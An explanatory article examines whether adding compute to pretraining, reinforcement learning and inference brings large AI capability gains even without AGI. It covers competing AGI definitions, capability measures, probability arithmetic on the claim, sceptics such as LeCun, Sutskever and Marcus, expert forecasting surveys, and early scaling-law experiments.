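# Does scaling compute produce large gains in AI capability even without artificial general intelligence?

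## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Since the early 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) has become far more capable, and developers have put far more computing power, or compute, into it. Many forecasts extend both trends into the future. They rest on the claim that AI systems will become much more capable as more compute goes into building and running them, whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

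The claim combines three premises, and a person can accept one while rejecting another. The growth premise is that the compute devoted to AI will keep increasing. This depends on money, chips and electricity, and it could be false even if adding compute still improved AI systems. The returns premise is that more compute makes systems more capable. Someone who accepts the growth premise but doubts this one should expect many new data centres but little gain in capability from them. The independence premise is that the gains do not require AGI, so a developer who adds compute gets a better system even if AGI takes thirty years or never comes.

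The independence premise does not imply that AGI is far away. It also does not support forecasts in which AI systems replace human researchers and then speed up their own development, because those forecasts depend on something close to AGI under many definitions.

### Where the compute goes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, software repeatedly gives the model an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Engineers count the arithmetic involved in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent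 experts. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second, nonstop, would need about 400 million years to do as many.

A developer can add compute in three places. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet good at following instructions. Adding compute to pretraining means training a larger model, using more data, or both.

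Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, adjusting the weights to make good outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can run huge numbers of attempts, each of which uses compute.

Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights usually stay fixed, but the developer or user can still use more compute by letting the model write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Every extra word requires another pass through the network. A developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its users, while each question adds a new inference cost.

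"More compute" can mean more pretraining, more of the training that follows it, or more compute at the time of use, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. For most of the past decade it mainly meant bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift since January 2025, with improvements coming increasingly from training after pretraining and from compute at the time of use. A slowdown in gains from pretraining would therefore not by itself refute the returns premise, and steady gains from pretraining cannot establish that reinforcement learning will keep producing improvements.

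### Efficiency and effective compute

Developers also get more performance from each FLOP as their methods and data improve. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

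Researchers often combine the two kinds of improvement in one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the usual definition: effective compute is the gain in compute efficiency multiplied by the physical training compute. Suppose a developer runs five times as many calculations as last year, using methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. Then

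effective compute = 3 × 5 = 15 times last year's.

The new model should perform about as well as one built with last year's methods and fifteen times last year's compute. Only a factor of five comes from hardware and electricity, and better methods account for the remaining factor of three. Because the factors multiply, analysts usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Log 5 is about 59% of log 15, so extra compute would get 59% of the credit here and better methods 41%.

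The division assumes that the new methods triple efficiency at every scale. If they triple it only in large runs, the threefold gain in efficiency depends partly on the fivefold increase in compute, and their contributions can't be fully separated. That possibility matters a good deal for the question of what causes the gains in capability.

### Which AGI?

A claim about gains without AGI depends on a definition of AGI, and the field has not agreed on one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. On their scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates, "Competent" performance begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" at the 90th. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses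 a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten domains taken from human intelligence research, such as reasoning, memory and vision, makes each worth 10% of the total score, and defines AGI as a score of 100%.

A system could meet one of these thresholds but not another. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out the kind of specialised know-how employers pay for, so a model could score 100% on their scale and still do an accountant's job poorly.

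Some people say that the models of 2026 are already AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. As Erika Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, those standards require broad and strong performance of the kind individual people show, up to olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving, but not revolutionary discoveries. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still put AGI two to three years away in an interview reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level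 AI could arrive by 2028*.

People who disagree about whether current systems are AGI may disagree very little about what the models can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family supported it. Three others did not, and the result for the economic family could not be determined without data on AI replacing workers. This is one author's scoring, and the systems have changed since, but newer models will not necessarily resolve the disagreement, because it comes from the definitions.

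The meaning of the claim about compute depends on the threshold for AGI. Under the threshold that Chen and colleagues set, the leading models already count as AGI, so the claim becomes a question about whether gains continue after AGI. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, uses a much stricter threshold in one of its documents. It reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. Under that definition, a system that could do every week-long office job in the world but failed at month-long ones would still not be AGI, and the independence premise is almost certain to hold. Because a stricter threshold always makes the premise easier to satisfy, anyone defending the claim has to choose a threshold before looking at the gains.

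If AGI is defined by the threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues, the premise is substantive and has some early support. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. That is a large rise, yet both models were well short of AGI and scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The scores don't show how much of the rise came from compute.

A person can also doubt that scaling will lead to AGI without denying that it brings gains. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that scaling still works well but that some leading researchers are looking for another route. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that larger language models alone will not reach human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the field must return to research, this time with big computers. Their doubts about where scaling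 leads are compatible with language models getting much better over the next decade.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, would rather drop the term "AGI" and name a concrete milestone, such as AI that fully automates AI research. That is better for forecasting, but most existing forecasts and surveys use "AGI", so its thresholds need to be stated each time.

### What counts as a large gain

"Much more capable" is just as slippery. At least four different quantities can stand behind it.

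Researchers who study pretraining measure a base model's loss, its average error when predicting text it has not seen. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in capability. OpenAI, in a post on its pretraining progress, put the loss on its main internal dataset at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of eight per cent. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 could also make productive use of step-by-step reasoning.

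Test scores are easier to understand but also easier to misread. A test has a maximum score, so progress on it must eventually flatten, and gaining ten points near the bottom may take much less ability than gaining ten near the top. Scores also depend on the software around the model, so they can rise with no change in the model's training. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society.

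A third measure is the length of task that a system can complete. The best-known version is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. That length depends heavily on the success rate required. In software development, the best systems covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

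Finally, capability can be measured by how much a model helps with paid work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested this in an experiment in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with a model's help. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by roughly 8%. That would be useful to an employer, but it is a much smaller change than the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the doubling time for that length at about seven months, which means it more than triples in a year.

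Both trends can be accurate. An assistant that handles longer tasks still saves little time if checking its output was already the slow part. OpenAI notes the sharpest mismatch: chain-of-thought reasoning, one of the biggest advances of recent years, drastically improves what a model can do but does not lower its loss at all. The newest models show smaller mismatches. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* had GPT-6 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many tests, in September 2026, but the model led only on mathematics and not on software engineering.

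No formula converts these quantities into one another, and none of them is measured in units of capability. A forecast of "large gains" that doesn't name a measure is therefore hard to test, because the forecaster can later pick whichever measure improved.

### Rising over time and rising because of compute

Even if every measure rises each year, the growth premise and the returns premise need separate evidence, because compute is not the only thing that changes over time. Methods also improve, data gets cleaner, and people learn how to use the tools.

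*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses an experiment to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. It relates the time that tasks took first to calendar time, which captures progress of every kind, and then to each model's training compute. By this estimate, compute accounts for about 56% of the time saved. The other 44% goes to algorithmic progress, a leftover category that includes users getting better at working with AI. These figures are only a rough guide, because if the models with more compute also had better methods behind them, the 56% includes some of the gains from those methods.

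Gains that depend on scaling can also be mistaken for progress in methods alone. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of this kind of gain depends on scale. Its experiments compared an older design of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of a modern transformer grew from 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so this kind of improvement looks modest until developers use enough compute. The study estimated that the move to transformers and a later change in how developers balanced model size against data made up 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like progress in methods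 would then be a consequence of scaling. The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates very far, from experiments below about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to conclusions at 10<sup>23</sup>.

However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. This is a real problem for the claim if "compute" means only the size of training runs, but less so for the broader claim, which also covers compute at the time of use. AI companies also use compute for research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experiments and other development work take up most of the compute they pay for. A better dataset or training method may have needed thousands of trial runs to identify. Whether to credit such a discovery to compute or to the researchers depends partly on how one defines the terms.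 A clearer answer requires experiments that change only the compute and keep the methods and data fixed, which are affordable with small models but extremely expensive with the largest.

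## Why the claim is said to hold whether AGI is likely or not

Experiments like those can test the returns premise, but the independence premise rests mostly on an argument. If AGI arrives soon, AI will have become much more capable. If it doesn't, developers will still add compute, which will still improve their models. So people should expect large gains whether or not they expect AGI soon.

In *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, comes close to saying this outright. He describes four drivers of progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer when they are used, and software that lets a model work through a task as an agent. He expects all four to continue until 2028, and perhaps until 2032, and so expects major further advances in that time. He leaves open which of two outcomes will follow,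 but both would be large gains. The advances may produce systems that speed up AI research and science, "whether we call these systems AGI or not", or the systems may keep failing at long, ill-defined work and remain tools, though much better ones than today's.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from a sceptical position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on one of their models' main weaknesses and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but will not have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that AGI still needs two or three more things. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the same assumption in their more cautious scenario, where AI progresses only as far as scaling takes it.

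None of these writers spells out why the gains should occur even if AGI is never reached. One possible argument is that past increases in compute improved models on a wide range of tasks, and the measured relationship between compute and performance does not indicate how much compute AGI would require. A developer who uses somewhat more compute should therefore get roughly the gain that this relationship predicts, whether further scaling eventually produces AGI or levels off short of it. This argument would not hold if performance has already begun to level off.

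The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2024) set out two hypotheses in a post on his AGI forecasts. Under the first, many problems that now look hard disappear at scale. Under the second, scaling is undeniably important, but developers reach its limits without achieving AGI and need ideas far from current methods. Both hypotheses allow for gains before any limit is reached. Under the second, however, the limit could be near or far, and someone who thinks it is very close should expect little from further scaling.

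### An early dispute over the same argument

Researchers argued over a version of this claim in 2018 and 2019. In May 2018, OpenAI's analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, also used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible.

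Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute objected, on different grounds. Ryan Carey disputed the growth premise. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 essay, summarises his argument that most of the trend came from companies spending more money, because the compute that a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest projects. Carey argued that even a company the size of Google or Amazon could not keep increasing its spending at that rate for more than about two and a half years. He still expected projects to pass some interesting milestones first, such as the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years.

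Ben Garfinkel raised a more fundamental objection in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), arguing that OpenAI's finding, if anything, weakened the case for expecting rapid progress. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, then each unit of compute had contributed less than they thought.

Suppose, as an invented example, that observers in 2018 believed compute was doubling once a year and judged that AI was making one unit of progress a year. They would have attributed one unit to each doubling. But a doubling every 3.5 months means about 3.4 doublings a year, so each doubling had produced only about 0.29 units. If money then ran short and compute growth slowed to one doubling a year, progress would also drop to about 0.29 units a year.

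Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default because people apply it to other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but find new drugs at the same rate, nobody takes the spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. He thought anyone who treats AI differently should explain why, though he acknowledged that a good explanation might exist.

*On AI and Compute* replies with a simple equation in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Someone who learns that compute is higher than expected can conclude either that the algorithms are worse than expected or that capability is higher than expected. Garfinkel's argument requires the first conclusion, so it assumes that people had measured capability accurately, which in 2018 they hadn't. This point is fair but limited, and the essay concedes that Garfinkel's default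 is probably right.

Carey was right about the pace. The essay puts AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Doubling every 3.5 months from there would have multiplied compute by more than 200 million by the end of 2025, but the largest runs grew by a factor in the thousands. Garfinkel's forecast was less accurate. He expected progress to slow fairly soon and observers to be underwhelmed by how far AI had got. Growth in compute did slow, but models went from barely staying on topic for two paragraphs in 2019 to answering PhD-level science questions within about five years. Better methods account for part of that progress, so it doesn't prove that the returns on compute were high. Garfinkel is also still right that rapid growth in compute is no evidence that compute works well.

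### The arithmetic

The argument becomes clearer with probabilities attached. Todd and Patel don't do this, so the formula here is also a reconstruction. Choose a date and a definition of a large gain. Assume that AGI by that date would count as a large gain. Then

P(large gain) = P(AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(large gain given no AGI).

Suppose someone thinks a large gain is 80% likely even if AGI doesn't arrive. If they give AGI a 5% chance, the overall chance of a large gain is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81. With AGI at 30% it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.86, and with AGI at 70% it is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.94. Two people who share the 80% estimate could therefore differ by 65 percentage points on AGI, about as much as informed people ever do, and by only 13 points on whether AI will become much more capable.

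For someone who gives AGI a 5% chance, the AGI case contributes 0.05 to the total probability of large gains, and the case without AGI contributes 0.76. Nearly all of the total therefore depends on the 0.8 probability of large gains without AGI, which is an assumption. The argument can show an AGI sceptic that doubting AGI is not enough to rule out large gains, but it can't persuade them that large gains are likely.

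The formula also requires both probabilities to refer to the same date. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100 does not show what to expect by 2030. The threshold for AGI must lie above current systems. Under the threshold that Chen and colleagues set, P(AGI) is already 1, so the formula makes a "large gain" certain even without further progress.

The calculation also leaves out compute. A new learning method that produced AGI on modest hardware would count towards P(AGI) without supporting the claim that scaling brings gains. To get the probability of gains caused by compute, the first term must also be multiplied by the probability that compute would be a main cause of AGI if it came. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance and puts that second probability at 80% would use 0.56 for the first term. If the probability of large gains without AGI is 0.8, the total falls from 0.94 to 0.80.

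### When a doubt about AGI is also a doubt about scaling

The worked example keeps the 0.8 fixed while the probability of AGI changes, but a real person's reason for doubting AGI often affects the 0.8 as well.

Two people might both give AGI a 5% chance for different reasons. One thinks language models lack some ingredient of human intelligence, such as the ability to keep learning after training. This person can still expect models to get much better at everything that doesn't need that ingredient, and can keep the 0.8. The other thinks scaling itself is failing, so that each new round of spending improves models less than the last and will soon barely improve them. This person might think a large gain without AGI is only 30% likely, which makes the total probability of a large gain 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.34.

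| Probability of AGI | Total if an ingredient is missing (0.8) | Total if scaling is failing (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The probability of AGI hardly affects the result in the middle column, but it matters a lot in the right-hand column, where the claim no longer holds "whether or not AGI is near". Most people will be somewhere between the two. Someone who puts the probability of AGI at 5% and finds the two reasons equally likely should use the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55, and will get a result of about 0.57.

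The same problem arises when people change their minds. Suppose someone lowers their probability of AGI from 70% to 5% after several very expensive training runs disappoint. The disappointment is evidence against both AGI and further gains, so the total probability of large gains falls from 0.94 to about 0.34. If they had instead lowered their probability of AGI to 5% because they concluded that continual learning was harder than it looked, the total would have fallen only to 0.81. A doubter's expectations for more compute should therefore depend on the reason for the doubt.

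### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun objects that language models learn passively from text and images, whereas animals also act and find out what happens. Transformer describes the alternative LeCun is working on. One part of the system would learn to predict the world in an abstract form that leaves out unimportant details. Another part would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. A robot running an early version learned to move objects it hadn't encountered before, but such systems still manage only fairly short and specific tasks.

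LeCun has been too confident about particular limits. In 2022 he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Todd points out that GPT-3.5 could answer the question within two months. This refutes the example, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to act in the physical world by reading about it, which is closer to LeCun's real concern. He doubts the route to AGI, which puts him in the middle column of the table. Todd says even LeCun now expects AGI within several years.

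Ilya Sutskever thinks the problem is that models generalise much worse than people, so what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he compares a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Developers choose the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they often take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on, which can make scores rise faster than usefulness.

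Sutskever's view of further scaling is harder to place in the table because it depends on what counts as a "large" gain. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. After news coverage presented this as the end of scaling, he clarified, without changing his view, that current methods will keep delivering improvements and progress won't stall, but something important will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His conditional probability must be high if a large gain means a clear and continuing improvement, but low if it means a transformation.

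Patel thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said AI would struggle with part of her work, which was looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that building a training programme for each one would never be worthwhile, whereas a new employee picks them up. As further evidence, he notes that AI companies pay for training tasks that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if they expected models to learn such things unaided any time soon. Patel thinks human-level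 learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

A commenter on Patel's essay offers two replies. The first is that models that can write all the code and help analyse experiments might speed up AI research enough to finish 5 to 15 years of remaining work in 1 to 3. The second is that a large group of AI systems might not need to learn as efficiently as a person. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience, build training tasks from it and update the shared model. They could then master a new job faster than people do, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, since nobody can practise in a thousand different wars. Patel had already rejected the first idea in his essay, because he finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that has defeated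 human researchers for most of a century.

Patel and the commenter disagree about when AGI will come, but both expect the models to improve a great deal before then. Their disagreement is therefore no reason to change the 0.8.

This was not always true of Patel's doubts. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), he wrote a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, then put 70% on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware leading to AGI by 2040. He put the other 30% on the sceptic being right, in which case language models and anything like them were doomed. The only outcome without AGI that he gave odds for was therefore one where scaling fails, as in the right-hand column. Two years later he still didn't think AGI was imminent, but his view had moved to the middle column.

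Some of the sceptic's evidence was out of date by then. The sceptic had said that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities, and that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. Todd reports that OpenAI's o3 later solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of the same test. The sceptic's other main worry was a shortage of training data, which particularly affects pretraining.

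### The case that scaling itself is failing

The psychologist Gary Marcus did most to popularise this view, with his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which may stop holding at any time, and that the measures they track are poor guides to real understanding. Marcus also thinks an ingredient is missing, and wants to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. But his doubts about scaling laws apply to the next increases in compute as well as to the eventual limit of scaling, so unlike LeCun's, they lower the 0.8.

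The idea that deep learning is hitting a wall seemed most plausible in late 2024. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* (2024) quotes a Reuters report that the leading laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat the nearly two-year-old GPT-4. The author had predicted something similar that June, because models had improved only marginally in more than a year, good training data was running out, and people inside the laboratories were spreading discouraging rumours.

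Todd argues that the sceptics overlooked gains from outside pretraining. Just as many people were saying that progress had stalled, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn an existing base model into o1, which scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. This result supports the broad version of the returns premise but not the narrow one, which covers pretraining alone. Bigger pretraining runs could have been bringing disappointing returns in 2024 even as reinforcement learning produced o1.

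The philosopher Toby Ord objects that steady increases in a model's accuracy require exponentially more compute. If every ten points on a test took ten times as much compute, for example, thirty points would take a thousand times as much. Scaling could therefore become unaffordable even if the scaling laws continued to hold. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* quotes Ord's objection and replies that a plateau would require several trends, each roughly constant for many years, to slow down dramatically at the same time. This reply would be strong if the trends were independent, but bigger training runs, more research and more compute for users all depend on investors' money, so a single loss of confidence could slow them together.

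Todd takes this possibility seriously, and his account of the best case against rapid progress may be the most serious problem for the independence premise. In that case, AI becomes superhuman at short, clearly defined tasks, but developers still find it hard to train models for long, messy work because nobody can check the results quickly and the training data contains few examples of it. Most professional jobs contain a lot of such work. If a software engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of the time, so output rises by a factor of only about 1.8. Companies might then earn too little from their models to justify training runs that cost over $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028.

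In Todd's pessimistic story, a missing ingredient does reduce later gains, because the growth premise fails. More compute would still improve the models, but nobody pays for enough of it. Someone who agrees with LeCun or Patel can more easily keep the 0.8 for the next few years than for the next fifteen. How quickly it should decline depends on how much money AI can earn without AGI. Patel forecasts hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, which would pay for many $10 billion training runs, so on his numbers the slowdown would come later than in Todd's story.

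Todd's forecast has a similar time limit. He thinks investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so the world will probably either reach AGI by about then or see progress slow significantly, though he allows for mixtures of the two. He expects large gains up to 2030 either way, but thinks that in the 2030s it will matter very much whether AGI has arrived.

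### How likely people think AGI is

The worked example used 5%, 30% and 70%, and surveys show that informed people's estimates vary about that widely. The surveys give much less information about why the estimates differ.

In a community survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, as *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* (2025) reports. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. AAAI (2025) combined the survey with the views of a panel of researchers in its report on the future of the field. The panel's list of weaknesses, in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular episodes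 and causal reasoning.

The 76% figure concerns whether scaling current approaches will lead to AGI, not when AGI will arrive. A respondent who expected AGI in 2032 through a new method could still have answered "very unlikely". The answers also don't show whether scaling will bring large gains short of AGI. The panel's list suggests missing ingredients more than failing returns, but 24 researchers wrote it, and the 475 respondents may have had other reasons. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Only 31% took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, for example, and the report includes a caveat that this group was self-selected.

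Forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a large 2023 survey, the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when two milestones would become feasible, regardless of when employers would adopt them. The first was high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was full automation of labour, defined as the point at which machines can do the same for every occupation. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) puts the first forecast, from 1,714 respondents, at a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for the second was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two 50% dates are 69 years apart. Respondents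 evidently had no settled forecast before they were asked.

Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, were more sceptical at the time. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* collects two of their forecasts from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. One group gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070, while another gave it 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050. The groups defined AGI differently, and both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

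The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and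 a slightly earlier central date of 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI comes this century. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for this lowers the typical expert's estimate to roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect "general AI" much sooner, in July 2033. The available estimates of the chance of AGI by around 2040 range from about 12% among superforecasters in 2022 to 70% from Patel in 2023, with the experts of 2026 at about 20%.

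Part of that spread comes from who answers. Commenters on the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that leaders of AI safety organisations are more worried about AI than other experts, because worry drew many of them to the work. The commenters added that these leaders probably expect AGI sooner for similar reasons. Academics may expect it later, since many of them work on alternatives to scaling.

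LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In an early wave, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), then presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the scenario would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. The objection is correct, because a person could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording of its report, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The 2026 AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a majority vote, so a panellist who thinks that AGI will come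 in 2040 and that colleagues will argue about it until 2050 should answer 2050.

None of the surveys here includes a question about the chance of a large gain without AGI, which is the estimate most relevant to the argument. The 2026 LEAP wave comes closest because it also included questions about smaller milestones. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The best published result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. These experts therefore expect task length to grow more than fivefold about two decades before their central date for AGI. They may have been too cautious. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, while the survey was still open.

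The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with the technologies of the century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with those of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that its effect would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's, though the same group gives AGI only about a 20% chance by then. If AGI would guarantee such an effect, the formula becomes 0.70 = 0.20 + 0.80 × q, so q, the chance of a very large effect without AGI, is about 0.63.

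This estimate is crude because it mixes averages with medians, and because AGI that arrived in 2039 might not have changed much by 2040. It also concerns effects on society, which depend on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect adoption to take decades. Experts who think AI would have a 63% chance of affecting society as much as electricity did, even without AGI, presumably think a large gain in capability is more likely than that. The survey had no question about how much of the gain they would credit to compute.

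## Training experiments that vary compute

Researchers have tested the returns premise most directly with small models.

### How a scaling experiment works

A team first chooses a network design, a body of text and a set of training settings. It then trains dozens or hundreds of models, varying only their size and the amount of text. Researchers measure size in parameters, or weights, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They fit a curve to the models' losses and extend it to predict the losses of models they haven't trained yet. Since nothing else changes, a lower loss has to come from the extra parameters and tokens, and therefore from the extra compute.

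In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting it by about 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude and did not flatten at the upper end, though the researchers expected it to eventually, because loss cannot fall to zero. Making a network forty times wider relative to its depth barely changed the loss.

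Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP. Extra compute can therefore go into a larger model, more text, or both. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this advice. Google DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

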